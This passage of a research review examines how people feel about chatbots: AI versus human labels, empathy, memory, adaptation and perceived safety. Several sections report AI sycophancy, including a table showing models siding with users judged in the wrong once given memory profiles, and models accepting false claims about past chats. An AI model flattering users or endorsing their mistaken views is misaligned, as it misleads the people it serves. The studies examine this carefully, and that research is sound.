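In deep talk, students who believed they were reading a human's answers felt closer to their partner when an AI had written them than when a human had, with a d of about 0.36. In small talk, the AI's average closeness score was 3.82 against 4.33 for the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in deep talk to self-disclosure, because it used more words about itself, emotions and other people, and students felt closer to partners who did so. This explanation is tentative, since the study used only six AI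 characters and six human writers. It is plausible, though, because real students may hold back painful memories that an AI playing a fictional student can describe without risk.

The paper's full title states that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages in the table fit this claim, since the AI's advantage is 0.63 points under the human label and nearly vanishes under the AI label. But the evidence for "only" is weak. If the label had no effect on the AI's advantage, a difference at least this large between the two columns would still occur by chance about one time in six. There is better evidence that students felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI (3.72) than to one they believed was human (4.17), whoever had written the answers, though this effect is small (d of about 0.25).

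Much of that gap had opened before the deep questions began. Kleinert and colleagues also measured closeness after three warm-up questions, which covered the partner's name and age, home, and studies. By our calculation from the reported increases, students who believed their partner was human were already about 0.27 points ahead, more than half of the final gap of 0.45. During the deep questions, closeness rose by 1.21 points under the human label and by 1.03 under the AI label. Knowing that the partner was a machine seems to have reduced initial closeness more than it slowed later growth.

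Students also wrote less when they thought the partner was an AI, about 182 words instead of 198. Those who wrote more felt closer, so the AI label may reduce closeness partly by making people less willing to engage. But people may also write more because they already like their partner.

The experiment may overstate the disadvantage of an AI label for an ordinary chatbot. Under that label, students read that an AI was 25 years old, studied at a university and had treasured memories. Similar claims to a human life seemed to backfire in Folk and colleagues' last experiment. A chatbot can ask about a user's treasured memory and respond to the answer without inventing a memory of its own. However, PaLM 2 produced its answers in February 2024, and a current model would probably write more convincing ones under either label.

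### Low expectations of a machine

An AI label can also help a chatbot. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, began with the expectations people bring to a conversation. They asked 499 employed Americans to rate how capable of empathy humans and AI systems in general are, on a scale from 1 to 7. Humans averaged 6.18 and AI systems averaged 2.77.

Each participant then described a recent unpleasant encounter with another person and discussed it with the same GPT-4o chatbot. Half believed they were talking with a trained support hotline worker. Afterwards, participants rated their chat partner's empathy from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". The chatbot scored 71.9 when people knew it was an AI and 65.5 when they believed it was a person (d = 0.28). It exceeded expectations in both groups, and by more in the group that had expected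 less.

Raveendhran and Foulk repeated this design with 294 people and added three statements about whether participants could count on "this form of support" to make them feel better after bad encounters. People who knew they had talked with an AI agreed more strongly (d = 0.33). They also rated empathy higher relative to their expectations, which accounted for part of the difference in agreement. So a chatbot seemed to give better support when people knew it was a chatbot, which appears to contradict Kleinert and colleagues.

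The size of this advantage is uncertain because Raveendhran and Foulk did not check whether participants believed that "Alex", the hotline worker, was human. GPT-4o writes long, fluent replies within seconds, so some participants probably suspected a machine, and they may have given low ratings just because they felt tricked.

A further experiment with 401 people avoided this problem by using real human supporters. The AI again exceeded expectations more than the humans did, and this was again associated with rating its support as more effective. But the confidence interval for that indirect effect barely excluded zero (0.002 to 0.31), and the AI's support was not rated significantly more effective overall (p = 0.25). The human supporters were other participants with no training, so even this comparison may have favored the AI.

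Exceeded expectations may also be a minor part of the explanation. In the experiment with 294 people, Raveendhran and Foulk tested exceeded expectations alongside two other reasons for the AI's advantage. The indirect effect through exceeded expectations was between 0.02 and 0.15, clearly smaller than the effect through the belief that the partner could help with other problems in future, which was between 0.21 and 0.56. People also felt freer to express negative emotions to an AI, which fits with the lower fear of judgement they reported in the other experiments.

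### How a label can help and hurt at once

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Kleinert and colleagues measured how close people felt. Raveendhran and Foulk's empathy question measured how far the partner exceeded people's expectations. Suppose a man rates empathy from 1 to 7. He expects a 6 from a hotline worker and feels that he gets a 6. He expects a 3 from a chatbot and feels that he gets a 5. The chatbot exceeded his expectations by two points, but he still found the hotline worker more empathetic.

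An experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), which Raveendhran and Foulk summarise, supports this reading. Replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans. But people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI, even if the wording was identical. The AI label therefore made people feel less understood in a setting where the partner was responding to them, so the invented biographies in Kleinert and colleagues' study cannot be the only reason for the label's negative effect.

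The ratings of effectiveness are harder to explain in terms of surprise, because they don't measure it. However, someone can count on a form of support without feeling close to its provider. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and will be available again next week, while a stranger on a hotline may not be. A person can reasonably prefer to rely on the chatbot while feeling that the stranger understood him better.

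The kind of conversation probably matters too. When two people are getting to know each other, each is interested in the other's life, and a chatbot has no life to talk about. But when someone shares a problem or good news, the attention is on them, and the listener's own life need not come up. This would explain why Folk and colleagues found no downside to believing that the partner was a chatbot, but not why Yin and colleagues did find one, unless people care more about who is listening when they feel bad than when they are celebrating.

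If part of a chatbot's appeal comes from people's low expectations, that part should fade as they get used to empathetic machines, a possibility Raveendhran and Foulk raise. They ran their experiments on empathy between September and November 2024, and a kind reply may no longer surprise people who have since spent two years with warmer chatbots. The benefit of the reply itself need not fade, because people can feel understood even when they expected empathy.

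## What adapting to the user adds to affirmation

According to the intimacy process model, people feel understood when a reply fits what they have said. A chatbot that adapts to its users should therefore make them feel more understood than one that affirms everyone in the same way. This is hard to test because adapted replies are often more affirming as well. For example, a chatbot that learns a user's opinion and then expresses the same opinion is both adapting to the user and agreeing with them. To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers would have to compare chatbots that affirm users equally and differ only in how much they adapt, and few experiments come close to this.

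### Shifting stance

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) studied a chatbot that changes its position to match the user's. They had 224 American adults discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o for an average of about six minutes. Opinions on this topic had been fairly evenly divided in a pretest. Every version of the chatbot began with a neutral overview of benefits and risks and then asked for the participant's view. The adaptive version inferred the participant's side from the answer and then argued only for that side. The consistent version kept presenting both sides.

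Sun and Wang combined each stance with either a complimentary or a neutral manner. The complimentary chatbot was warm and gave praise such as "That's an excellent point!", while the neutral one kept to professional language. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity from 1 to 7 by answering whether it had come across as artificial, insincere or pretending in order to please.

| Manner | Authenticity with adaptive stance | Authenticity with consistent stance |
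|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adopting the user's view lowered authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot also praised people and raised it by 0.38 points when the chatbot did not. A gap this large would be unusual if praise did not change the effect of adopting the user's view (p = 0.033). Judging by the reported standard errors, though, either difference alone could easily be due to chance. In a mediation analysis, trust followed the same pattern as authenticity, though the two are only correlated.

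Agreement and praise had different advantages. People who talked with the adaptive chatbot felt less reactance than those who talked with the consistent chatbot (2.09 against 2.75). Reactance is the irritation and fault-finding that arise when people feel pushed towards a view. Lower reactance was associated with more trust in the chatbot's competence. Praise gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was also associated with more trust.

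Sun and Wang suggest that combining agreement with praise can backfire because of how people interpret friendly signals. We tend to accept a single one without much thought, but several at once make us wonder what the other person wants. A customer may believe a car salesman who says he shares her dislike of diesel engines, but if he also admires her knowledge of engines, she starts to think about his commission. Among the participants who got both agreement and praise, 26 wrote sceptical comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Ten complained that it added little of substance.

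When a chatbot agrees with people without praising them, they can take the agreement as a sign that their arguments are good. One man who talked with the neutral, adaptive chatbot thought it agreed with him because he was making good points. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun argues that a shift in opinion is much harder to detect when the tone stays neutral. This would also explain why agreement made people feel understood in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, where both chatbots had the same tone, and why Rehani and colleagues found that people had less trust in chatbots that seemed obsequious.

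It is unclear how much the praise contributed to the result. Participants' ratings of how warm and complimentary the chatbot was averaged 4.97 for the complimentary version and 4.81 for the neutral one, so the two seem to have felt similar. The neutral version was also more formal, so praise was not the only difference between them. The topic, self-driving cars, was impersonal, whereas someone who has just described a divorce may want kind words enough not to question them.

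The experiment also can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of affirmation, because the adaptive chatbot always ended up agreeing with the user. To separate them, Sun and Wang would have needed a version that took the user's side from its first message. People might have found that version just as authentic, or just as fawning, as the adaptive one. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how two kinds of affirmation, agreement and praise, work together.

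### Matching openness and style

A chatbot's openness is easier to separate from agreement, since it can talk about itself without endorsing anything the user says. In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) had 372 people chat about films and life during the COVID-19 pandemic with a bot that had three levels of self-disclosure. At the factual level, it mentioned only things it had supposedly done, such as watching *Titanic*. At the cognitive level it also gave opinions, and at the emotional level it gave opinions and described feelings.

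A fourth group talked to an adaptive bot. It used a small language model that Liang and colleagues had trained to classify each of the user's sentences by level of disclosure. The bot began with facts and then moved up to the highest level the user had reached so far. For instance, if a user wrote that lockdown had made her lonely, the bot could talk about feelings from then on.

People found the adaptive bot less warm than the emotional one on both topics. On films, they also found it less warm than the bot that gave opinions. Overall, it did about as well as the purely factual bot, or slightly better. Liang and colleagues think it seemed passive because it opened up only after the user did.

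In the other three groups, users' most common level of disclosure tended to be one or two levels below the bot's. If the adaptive bot waits for the user to go first, and the user tends to stay below the bot, the conversation may never get much beyond facts. The adaptive bot therefore probably revealed less than the emotional one, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of matching from the effect of how much the bot discloses. The emotional bot also expressed empathy, which is closer to affirmation than to disclosure. To isolate matching, researchers could compare the adaptive bot with one that reveals just as much, but at moments unrelated to what the user has revealed.

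Copying the user's way of writing did no better. People who get on well tend to use small words, such as pronouns and articles, at similar rates. Brandt and Wang (2025) tried to reproduce this in *The Adaptation Paradox*. Before each reply, their adaptive chatbot analysed the small words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into a style instruction, such as to be casual and social. The static chatbot's only instruction was to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal.

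After ten minutes of conversation, the 162 participants rated the static chatbot as more satisfying and more personal than the adaptive one. They even rated it as more adaptive (4.14 out of 5, against 3.74). Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot's style changed so much between replies that it seemed to have no stable character.

This explanation comes from exploratory analyses, and Brandt and Wang did not vary coherence directly. Averaged over the conversation, the two chatbots also matched their users' style about equally well. The adaptive one was only better at maintaining the match in later messages. So this way of producing a match seems to put people off, but the experiment provides little evidence about how a closer match would affect them.

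### Mirroring emotion

Companion chatbots often mirror their users' emotions. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), an analysis of chat logs, found that the main emotion in a chatbot's reply matches the main emotion in the user's preceding message far more often than it would by chance. Some of this must come from the subject of the conversation, since a message about a funeral and any decent reply to it will both contain sadness. The logs also can't show whether the mirroring makes people feel understood.

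Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, tested this by having a small humanoid robot interview 42 university students about their study habits, sleep and coffee. For 27 of them, software estimated the main emotion in what the student had just said, and the robot replied with a prewritten line suited to that emotion. The other 15 heard a neutral script. Students found the emotionally matched robot more empathetic and credited it with more of a mental life. But they did not express more emotion or reveal more about themselves, and they were no more persuaded by its views on sleep and caffeine.

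The neutral robot used no emotional language, so the students may have been responding to emotional language in general. A third robot that answered worry with cheerfulness would have helped test this. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) gives some reason to think that accuracy matters. It describes an augmented reality therapy system whose avatars took on the mood that users described. Some of its 16 users found this engaging, and the paper concludes that accurate mirroring deepens engagement but inaccurate mirroring risks breaking the illusion. That conclusion rests on ratings and comments from very few people.

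Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, come closer to separating adaptation from affirmation. Their 20 participants each talked with a counsellor in virtual reality, and the study varied whether the counsellor used verbally attuned replies and whether it copied the participant's movements. The attuned replies picked up details the participant had mentioned, validated feelings and offered light reassurance. When it copied movements, the counsellor smiled, frowned, tilted its head or slouched two to four seconds after the participant did.

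In the study by Gomez and colleagues, attuned wording was the most reliable influence on how empathetic the counsellor seemed. Copying the client's movements had at most a marginal effect on how human it seemed. Copying movements, such as tilting the head when the client does, is adaptation without affirmation. The attuned wording combined adaptation with validation, and the study did not test the two separately.

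However, an experiment with 20 people could easily miss a modest benefit of copying their movements. Participants whom the counsellor copied more often tended to rate it as more empathetic. But their smiles and frowns triggered the copying, so the more expressive participants may just have given higher ratings.

### Remembering earlier conversations

A chatbot can mention what it remembers about a user, or use it to shape a reply without mentioning it. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) tested the effect of mentioning it. Once a week for three weeks, 169 people talked with a chatbot about flossing. One version quoted what they had said the week before ("My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss"), another paraphrased it ("Last week you said that your teeth hurt"), and a third referred to the earlier conversation only in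 general terms.

People found both chatbots that recalled their remarks more intelligent and more engaged in the discussion, but they were no more eager to keep using them and did not write longer answers. Being quoted exactly made people more concerned that the chatbot was collecting too much information about them, although concern was low in all three groups. The discussion was about flossing, and concern might be higher with a more sensitive subject.

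The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues was far larger, with 2,028 British adults, and randomly varied whether the model could see a participant's earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 83.6 on a 0–100 scale when it had access and 33.0 when it did not. But access had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model.

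These results are compatible, because "engaging" has different meanings in the two studies. Cox and colleagues asked whether the chatbot seemed engaged in the discussion and paid attention, which is close to perceived responsiveness. Kirk and colleagues asked how engaging people found the model. Memory can make a chatbot seem more attentive without making it more engaging to talk to. Consistent with this, memory in the four-week trial did slightly change how people saw the model. It moved their view about 3 points out of 100 from "tool" towards "friend", and made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious.

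Memory may also have added little because warmth already makes users feel known. A sentence such as "I've been thinking about how hard this must be for you" sounds personal even though it would suit almost anyone. Among participants whose model could not access earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding version did.

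An older experiment, *Keep Me Updated!* (2022), found a greater benefit from memory. Paid online workers held series of five conversations with a chatbot, imagining that a week or two had passed between them. A chatbot without memory became less engaging and less human-like over the series, while chatbots with memory stayed at about the same level. In the last conversations, a chatbot that replaced outdated facts did better than one that only added new facts to the old. The workers were in an invented relationship with the chatbot and had little besides continuity to judge, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants were discussing real concerns or politics and could benefit from each conversation by itself.

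A null effect on average can also hide a mix of reminders that people liked and reminders that annoyed them. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users of AI companions about memory and heard about both. One woman was pleased when her companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried yet. But it also asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been in low spirits two days earlier. Another user wanted an iced drink, and the companion said to avoid cold things because of an old preference. Both unwelcome reminders drew on accurate memories that no longer fitted the situation. Eight interviews can't establish how common such mistakes are.

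### Memory and sycophancy

Memory can also make a chatbot more affirming. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, producing about 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile, which was a model's summary of the student based on that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

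| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini sided with the user in fewer than a third of its replies without a profile, and in roughly three quarters with one. The profile, a short summary, had more effect than the complete conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues point out that it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and some models may interpret this as an instruction to be agreeable. Knowledge of the user can't fully explain the increase, because Llama and Gemini also became more sycophantic, by 15 and 9 points, after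 long conversations unrelated to the student.

Knowledge of the user did matter when Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain political issues. Students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to the chat history brought explanations closer to a student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views correctly.

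*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also finds more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, in tests of five models and three such systems. Much of the increase arises when the system extracts facts to store. One remedy the paper proposes is to keep the chatbot's own replies in the record, which suggests that extraction loses the chatbot's corrections. For example, if a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the chatbot corrects him, a system that stores only his side of the conversation will later retrieve his belief without the correction. Memory can also lead a chatbot to affirm things that never happened. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, includes cases where a model goes along with a false claim about what the user told it before.

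These tests measured models' replies, not how the extra affirmation made people feel. They do complicate any experiment that compares chatbots with and without memory, since the one with memory may also be more sycophantic. This could explain the small shift towards "friend" in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Cox and colleagues largely avoided the problem, because their chatbot followed a script that varied little except in how it referred to earlier remarks. Their result is therefore the best evidence that any form of adaptation matters separately from affirmation, but it supports only the modest claim that people feel a chatbot is paying attention when it recalls what they said. For stance, openness, style and emotion, no experiment has yet separated the benefit of matching the user from the benefit of agreement or warmth.

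## Why talking to a machine can feel safe and controllable

Perceived safety is the expectation that opening up will not lead to judgement, rejection or other social harm. Suppose a man has started drinking again and tells a chatbot before he tells his wife. He may feel safe because the chatbot is not a person, so it can't lose respect for him or tell his brother. He may also feel safe because it almost always replies kindly, or because he controls the topic, the pace and when to stop. A chatbot that remembers what people tell it can seem more attentive, but some people are more comfortable confiding in one that claims to forget.

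Of these three sources of safety, affirmation directly changes only the kindness of the replies. A blunt chatbot is no more likely to talk to the man's brother, and he can close the app whatever it writes. Affirmation could still affect the other two indirectly. Participants in the experiments by Telari and colleagues saw the warm chatbot as more human, which might bring back some of the worry about being judged. A chatbot that goes along with whatever the man says might also make him feel more in control of the conversation, even though his options are the same.

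### A listener that cannot judge or gossip

As early as 1973, researchers found that people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly when a computer asked them, according to *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014). For their own experiment, Gratch and colleagues used a virtual human, an animated interviewer who asked about symptoms such as poor sleep and responded with nods and phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that". They told some participants that a computer controlled her, and others that she was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In both groups, a hidden operator actually ran some of the interviews and software ran the rest.

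People who believed a computer controlled the interviewer feared negative evaluation less than those who believed a person did (average scores of 16.54 and 18.61). They also tried less hard to make a good impression, according to a questionnaire that measures this indirectly (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a computer or a person was actually in control made no detectable difference to either score. The interviewer had the same supportive phrases in both groups, so believing that no person is listening seems to make people feel somewhat safer even without extra affirmation. Similarly, Raveendhran and Foulk found that people feared judgement less when they knew their chat partner was an AI.

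The paper reports a d of 0.75 for fear of evaluation, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. Gratch and colleagues also excluded more than 60 of the 239 participants because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. People who doubt what an experimenter tells them may differ from people who believe it, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable. The human version also involved a hidden stranger watching a screen, which is more unnerving than an ordinary conversation. One participant complained about the people listening in the other room. The experiment shows that people relax when they think nobody is watching, but they might have relaxed just as much with a friend.

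Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found no such benefit. Disinhibition means showing less restraint than people normally do in front of others. The researchers asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation, either face to face, with a doctor through a computer, or with a chatbot called MindGuideBot. The conversation was the same each time and ended with a question about whether the patient ever saw or heard things that others did not.

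| Imagined consultation | Disinhibition | Willingness to disclose | Belief that the partner was a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 4.76 | 4.78 | 3.10 |
| Doctor through a computer | 4.52 | 4.23 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 4.44 | 3.85 | 5.92 |

The differences in disinhibition could easily be due to chance. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but only the comparison with the face-to-face consultation supports this. Willingness to disclose did not differ reliably between the chatbot and the doctor who typed (p = 0.15). Many people in the typing doctor's group also seem to have thought they were chatting with a machine, so we can learn little about the effect of a human listener by comparing these two groups.

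The disagreement with Gratch and colleagues may be due to differences in what people stood to gain. Someone who hears voices has a good reason to tell a doctor, who can arrange treatment, and may accept some embarrassment in return. The people who talked to the virtual human were volunteers recruited online, and they probably expected little help from either version. Participants in the medical experiment also only imagined the conversation, and people may not know how they would behave in a real one. Still, the students in Kleinert and colleagues' study wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, so believing that a listener is a machine evidently doesn't make people less restrained in every setting.

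### Expecting the worst of people

How safe a machine feels also depends on how threatening the human alternative seems. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked nearly 1,900 people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate what it would be like to share it with an AI chatbot and with a human stranger. On average, participants expected the stranger to be more judgemental than the chatbot (d = 0.71). This difference came almost entirely from the two thirds who preferred to talk to the AI, who expected a gap of 1.93 points. Those who preferred the human expected practically no gap (0.06 points).

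People who preferred the AI also thought it would keep their story more private than a human would, while people who preferred the human thought the opposite. The ratings don't establish that these beliefs cause the preference, since people who like talking to chatbots may come to think well of them in other ways too.

Shi and colleagues then had some of these people share their experience in a five-minute text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI or a human stranger, who had instructions to be supportive. Participants found the AI 0.52 points less judgemental than they had expected, and the human strangers 1.23 points less (d = 1.02). They had expected the strangers to be 1.32 points more judgemental than the AI, so these changes would close about half of that gap.

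Chatbots therefore seem safe partly because people are too pessimistic about how others will respond. This doesn't show that the fear is mostly imaginary, because the human listeners were anonymous and had been told to be kind. A mother who hears that her son has left his job may well react as he feared, and their relationship will continue afterwards.

### The stranger and the companion

Even if a chatbot can't judge users, it may remember what they tell it, and that information might come up again or reach someone else. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested how much this matters by having 127 Americans talk with a chatbot in two sessions, about 24 hours apart. One version introduced itself as a friendly stranger who would not remember the conversation. The other introduced itself as a companion who would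 get to know the user, and it displayed the earlier conversation on the screen in the second session.

In one session, the chatbot asked emotional questions, such as ones about loneliness and painful losses. In the other, it asked about topics like favourite books and recipes. Half the participants had the emotional session on the first day and half on the second. The table shows how they rated that session on a scale of 1 to 7.

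| Emotional questions came in | Comfort with stranger | Comfort with companion | Enjoyment with stranger | Enjoyment with companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 5.92 | 5.20 | 5.09 | 4.88 |
| Second session | 6.04 | 5.87 | 4.77 | 5.70 |

People felt more comfortable with the stranger only when the emotional questions came first. After a conversation about books and cooking, they felt almost equally comfortable with both, and they enjoyed the emotional session more with the companion. One participant said the easy topics had let them get to know the chatbot before opening up. Others found the companion intrusive when it began with questions about loneliness.

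People treat each other in a similar way. A passenger may tell a stranger on a train about her divorce because they will never meet again, but she would expect a new neighbour to begin with something lighter. People seem to treat a chatbot that promises a lasting relationship like the neighbour. If so, memory can make a first conversation feel less safe but do no harm later, which matters for companies whose chatbots now remember users by default.

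The evidence for the order effect is only suggestive, because there were about 30 people in each combination of chatbot and order. The stranger also said in its greeting that forgetting would help it remain "judgement free", so the comfort may have come partly from a promise not to judge. Every participant met one of the two characters, so the experiment can't show whether the stranger put people at ease or the companion made them wary. People did not write reliably longer answers to the stranger or rate themselves as more honest, so the comfort did not clearly make them more open.

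### Replies that are reliably kind

In the experiments above, researchers changed what people believed about the listener, while its replies stayed much the same. To find out whether affirmation creates safety, they would have to change the replies and keep people's beliefs the same. *Bridging Psychological Safety and Skill Guidance* (2026) comes closest, with two versions of a small robot, running GPT-4, that coached people for interviews. One version followed the psychologist Carl Rogers' principle of unconditional positive regard, which means accepting a person whatever they say. It also nodded warmly and made welcoming arm movements. The other version moved through the questions with brief acknowledgements such as "Understood".

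People felt safer with the accepting robot and rated their relationship with it far higher (d = 2.96). The size of this difference probably reflects both the accepting robot's kindness and the other robot's coldness. The robots also differed in sympathy and gestures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of affirmation. Still, the experiment provides evidence that the style of replies can change how safe people feel, even when they know throughout that the listener is a machine. Feeling safe was not enough for participants, who also wanted more constructive guidance than a purely positive coach gave them.

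Some users whose online posts appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) valued ChatGPT's sycophancy because it let them explore ideas without judgement. One of the seven students interviewed for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) liked never being disappointed by the AI. These comments suggest that reliability matters as well as kindness. A good friend who usually responds warmly to bad news might sometimes be impatient, so telling her always carries a small risk.

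But kindness can make people suspicious. One user interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without addressing the problem behind it. Sympathy, like the praise in Sun and Wang's experiment, may make people wonder what the chatbot or the company behind it is trying to achieve. Affirmation probably increases perceived safety only while people don't question the motive behind it.

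### Steering the conversation

Most of what researchers know about controllability, the sense of steering a conversation, comes from interviews. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who used AI companions or general chatbots for companionship. One talked through a worry with an AI companion at two in the morning until it faded, because calling a friend at that hour seemed unreasonable. Another could talk to the AI for hours, whereas a therapist was available for an hour every other week.

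A user can start and stop whenever he likes, and he owes the chatbot nothing for listening. With a friend, he would have to consider how talking only about himself, repeating himself and then leaving abruptly would affect the friendship. Several people told Eom and Renner that they did not want to burden those around them. A student in the study of attachment styles did not worry about hurting the AI's feelings.

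People can become less willing to control a chatbot as they grow attached to it. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with chatbots, one user compared their role to that of a film director with absolute control over the set. But some users who became deeply involved wanted a partner who would act independently, and commanding it began to feel wrong. They gave up some control to make the relationship feel more genuine, though they could still rewrite the chatbot's instructions.

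No experiment appears to have varied how affirming a chatbot is and measured how much control users feel over the conversation. The evidence linking the two comes from interviews and surveys. Dolan mentions no rise in the need for control being met by Telari and colleagues' warm chatbot, and that need concerns influence over other people rather than over the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues measured certainty about next steps, which differs from controllability because users can feel certain about what to do next even when the chatbot led the whole conversation.

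Affirming responses could make users feel either more or less in control. Pulipaka and colleagues found that affirming chatbots were often easier to steer towards a desired conclusion when a simulated user kept arguing. A person who wins every argument may well feel in charge. But someone who asks for harsh criticism of a short story and keeps getting praise can't steer the conversation where he wants. Researchers could test this with Ibrahim and colleagues' two chatbots by adding a few questions about who decided the conversation's topic, pace and ending.

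### Social anxiety, autistic traits and the compensation argument

Control should matter most to people who find human contact threatening. According to the compensation argument, people who struggle with face-to-face contact seek the same rewards through a less risky channel. Socially anxious people fear being judged, and a live conversation gives them little time to plan a reply and few polite ways to leave. They should therefore prefer a partner that answers warmly, does not judge and waits as long as they need. Older research used this argument to explain why anxious people preferred online messages. A chatbot removes more of the risk because there is no person at the other end to disapprove.

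Shen, Liu and Yan (2026) make this argument in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, which reports a survey of 395 adult chatbot users in China. More socially anxious people relied more on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions. The link was modestly weaker among people who felt well supported by friends and family, which fits the idea that chatbots compensate for something missing. But the survey did not measure controllability, so people may have relied on chatbots for another reason, such as their constant availability. Because it surveyed people only once, it also can't rule out that heavy reliance made some of them more anxious about human contact.

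Some experimental evidence supports the broader idea that anxious people open up to machines. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch compared interviews with virtual humans to interviews with videos of real people, and found that socially anxious participants disclosed more about themselves to the virtual humans. However, the experiment varied the listener but not how much control participants had.

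*Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots* (Suriano, Fabio and Plebe, 2025), however, found virtually no correlation between social anxiety and emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a survey of 286 young Italian users (r = 0.027, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Autistic traits correlated weakly with attachment (r = 0.176), corresponding to about 3% of the differences in attachment between people. People who scored lower on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes also tended to be slightly more attached (r = −0.195).

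Suriano and colleagues suggest that chatbots attract people with autistic traits more because they are predictable than because they offer a way to avoid others. Text has no facial expressions to decode, and a chatbot's replies can usually be taken literally. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask how predictable people found ChatGPT. An autistic user whom Eom and Renner interviewed gave a reason closer to social anxiety, saying that people were judgmental about the user's oversharing and that AI felt safer. Both reasons may apply to the same person, since people with more autistic traits in the Italian survey also tended to be more socially anxious (r = 0.527).

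The two surveys are compatible because reliance and attachment are different. Someone who dreads phone calls might ask a chatbot to help with every difficult email and feel no affection for it. Suriano and colleagues measured affection with a questionnaire originally written about attachment to brands, which may miss some of what people feel towards a conversational partner. On the present evidence, the compensation argument explains why anxious people might turn to chatbots, but it doesn't predict that they will become fond of the chatbots.

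### What the company can store and change

The main objection is that this safety is partly an illusion. A chatbot has no friends to tell, but the company that runs it can store what people write. Gratch and colleagues quote an older description of computers as offering "an illusion of privacy", in which answers seem to disappear into the machine. In their own experiment, how safe people felt depended on who they believed was listening. Some participants who thought they were talking to a computer had a human operator choosing the replies in another room, and they felt no less safe than those whose interviewer was automated.

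Similarly, one participant in the stranger experiment decided to share personal information freely, reassured that the chatbot would forget it. But Cox and colleagues were logging every message, including those sent to the forgetful stranger, although they did not read the contents. People who talked with the companion were warier, and one suspected that it was only being friendly to harvest information. Their wariness may have been a more accurate response than the other group's comfort.

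Control also has limits that users may not notice until the company changes its product. In 2023, Italy sanctioned Replika over the risk that children would see erotic content. The company removed all such content, and companions began calling users' suggestions gross, according to *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023). For many users, who had chosen a partner that would not reject them, this felt like a real break-up. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit posts, found that people tried harder to steer their companions after damaging model updates. Some of what looks like control may therefore be an attempt to restore what an update removed.

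People who confide in a chatbot often worry about how particular people would react or whether they would gossip, and talking to a chatbot does lower that risk. One participant in the stranger experiment was glad that what they said would not become gossip among mutual acquaintances, and a stored conversation doesn't normally reach those acquaintances either. If the man who has started drinking again can describe the problem without watching his wife's face, he may find the words he needs to tell her. Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's survey also described their interactions as reliable and safe, although people who had stopped using the app after a bad experience were unlikely to answer.

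This reply is convincing about embarrassment and gossip, but not about data. A leaked conversation could harm the man far more than an awkward evening with his brother, even if a leak is much less likely. The reply is also more convincing for someone who occasionally talks through a problem than for someone whose main companion is a chatbot. If an update spoils the conversation, the occasional user can switch to another service, but the other may lose the one listener she trusted.

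## When affirming replies lead people to disclose more

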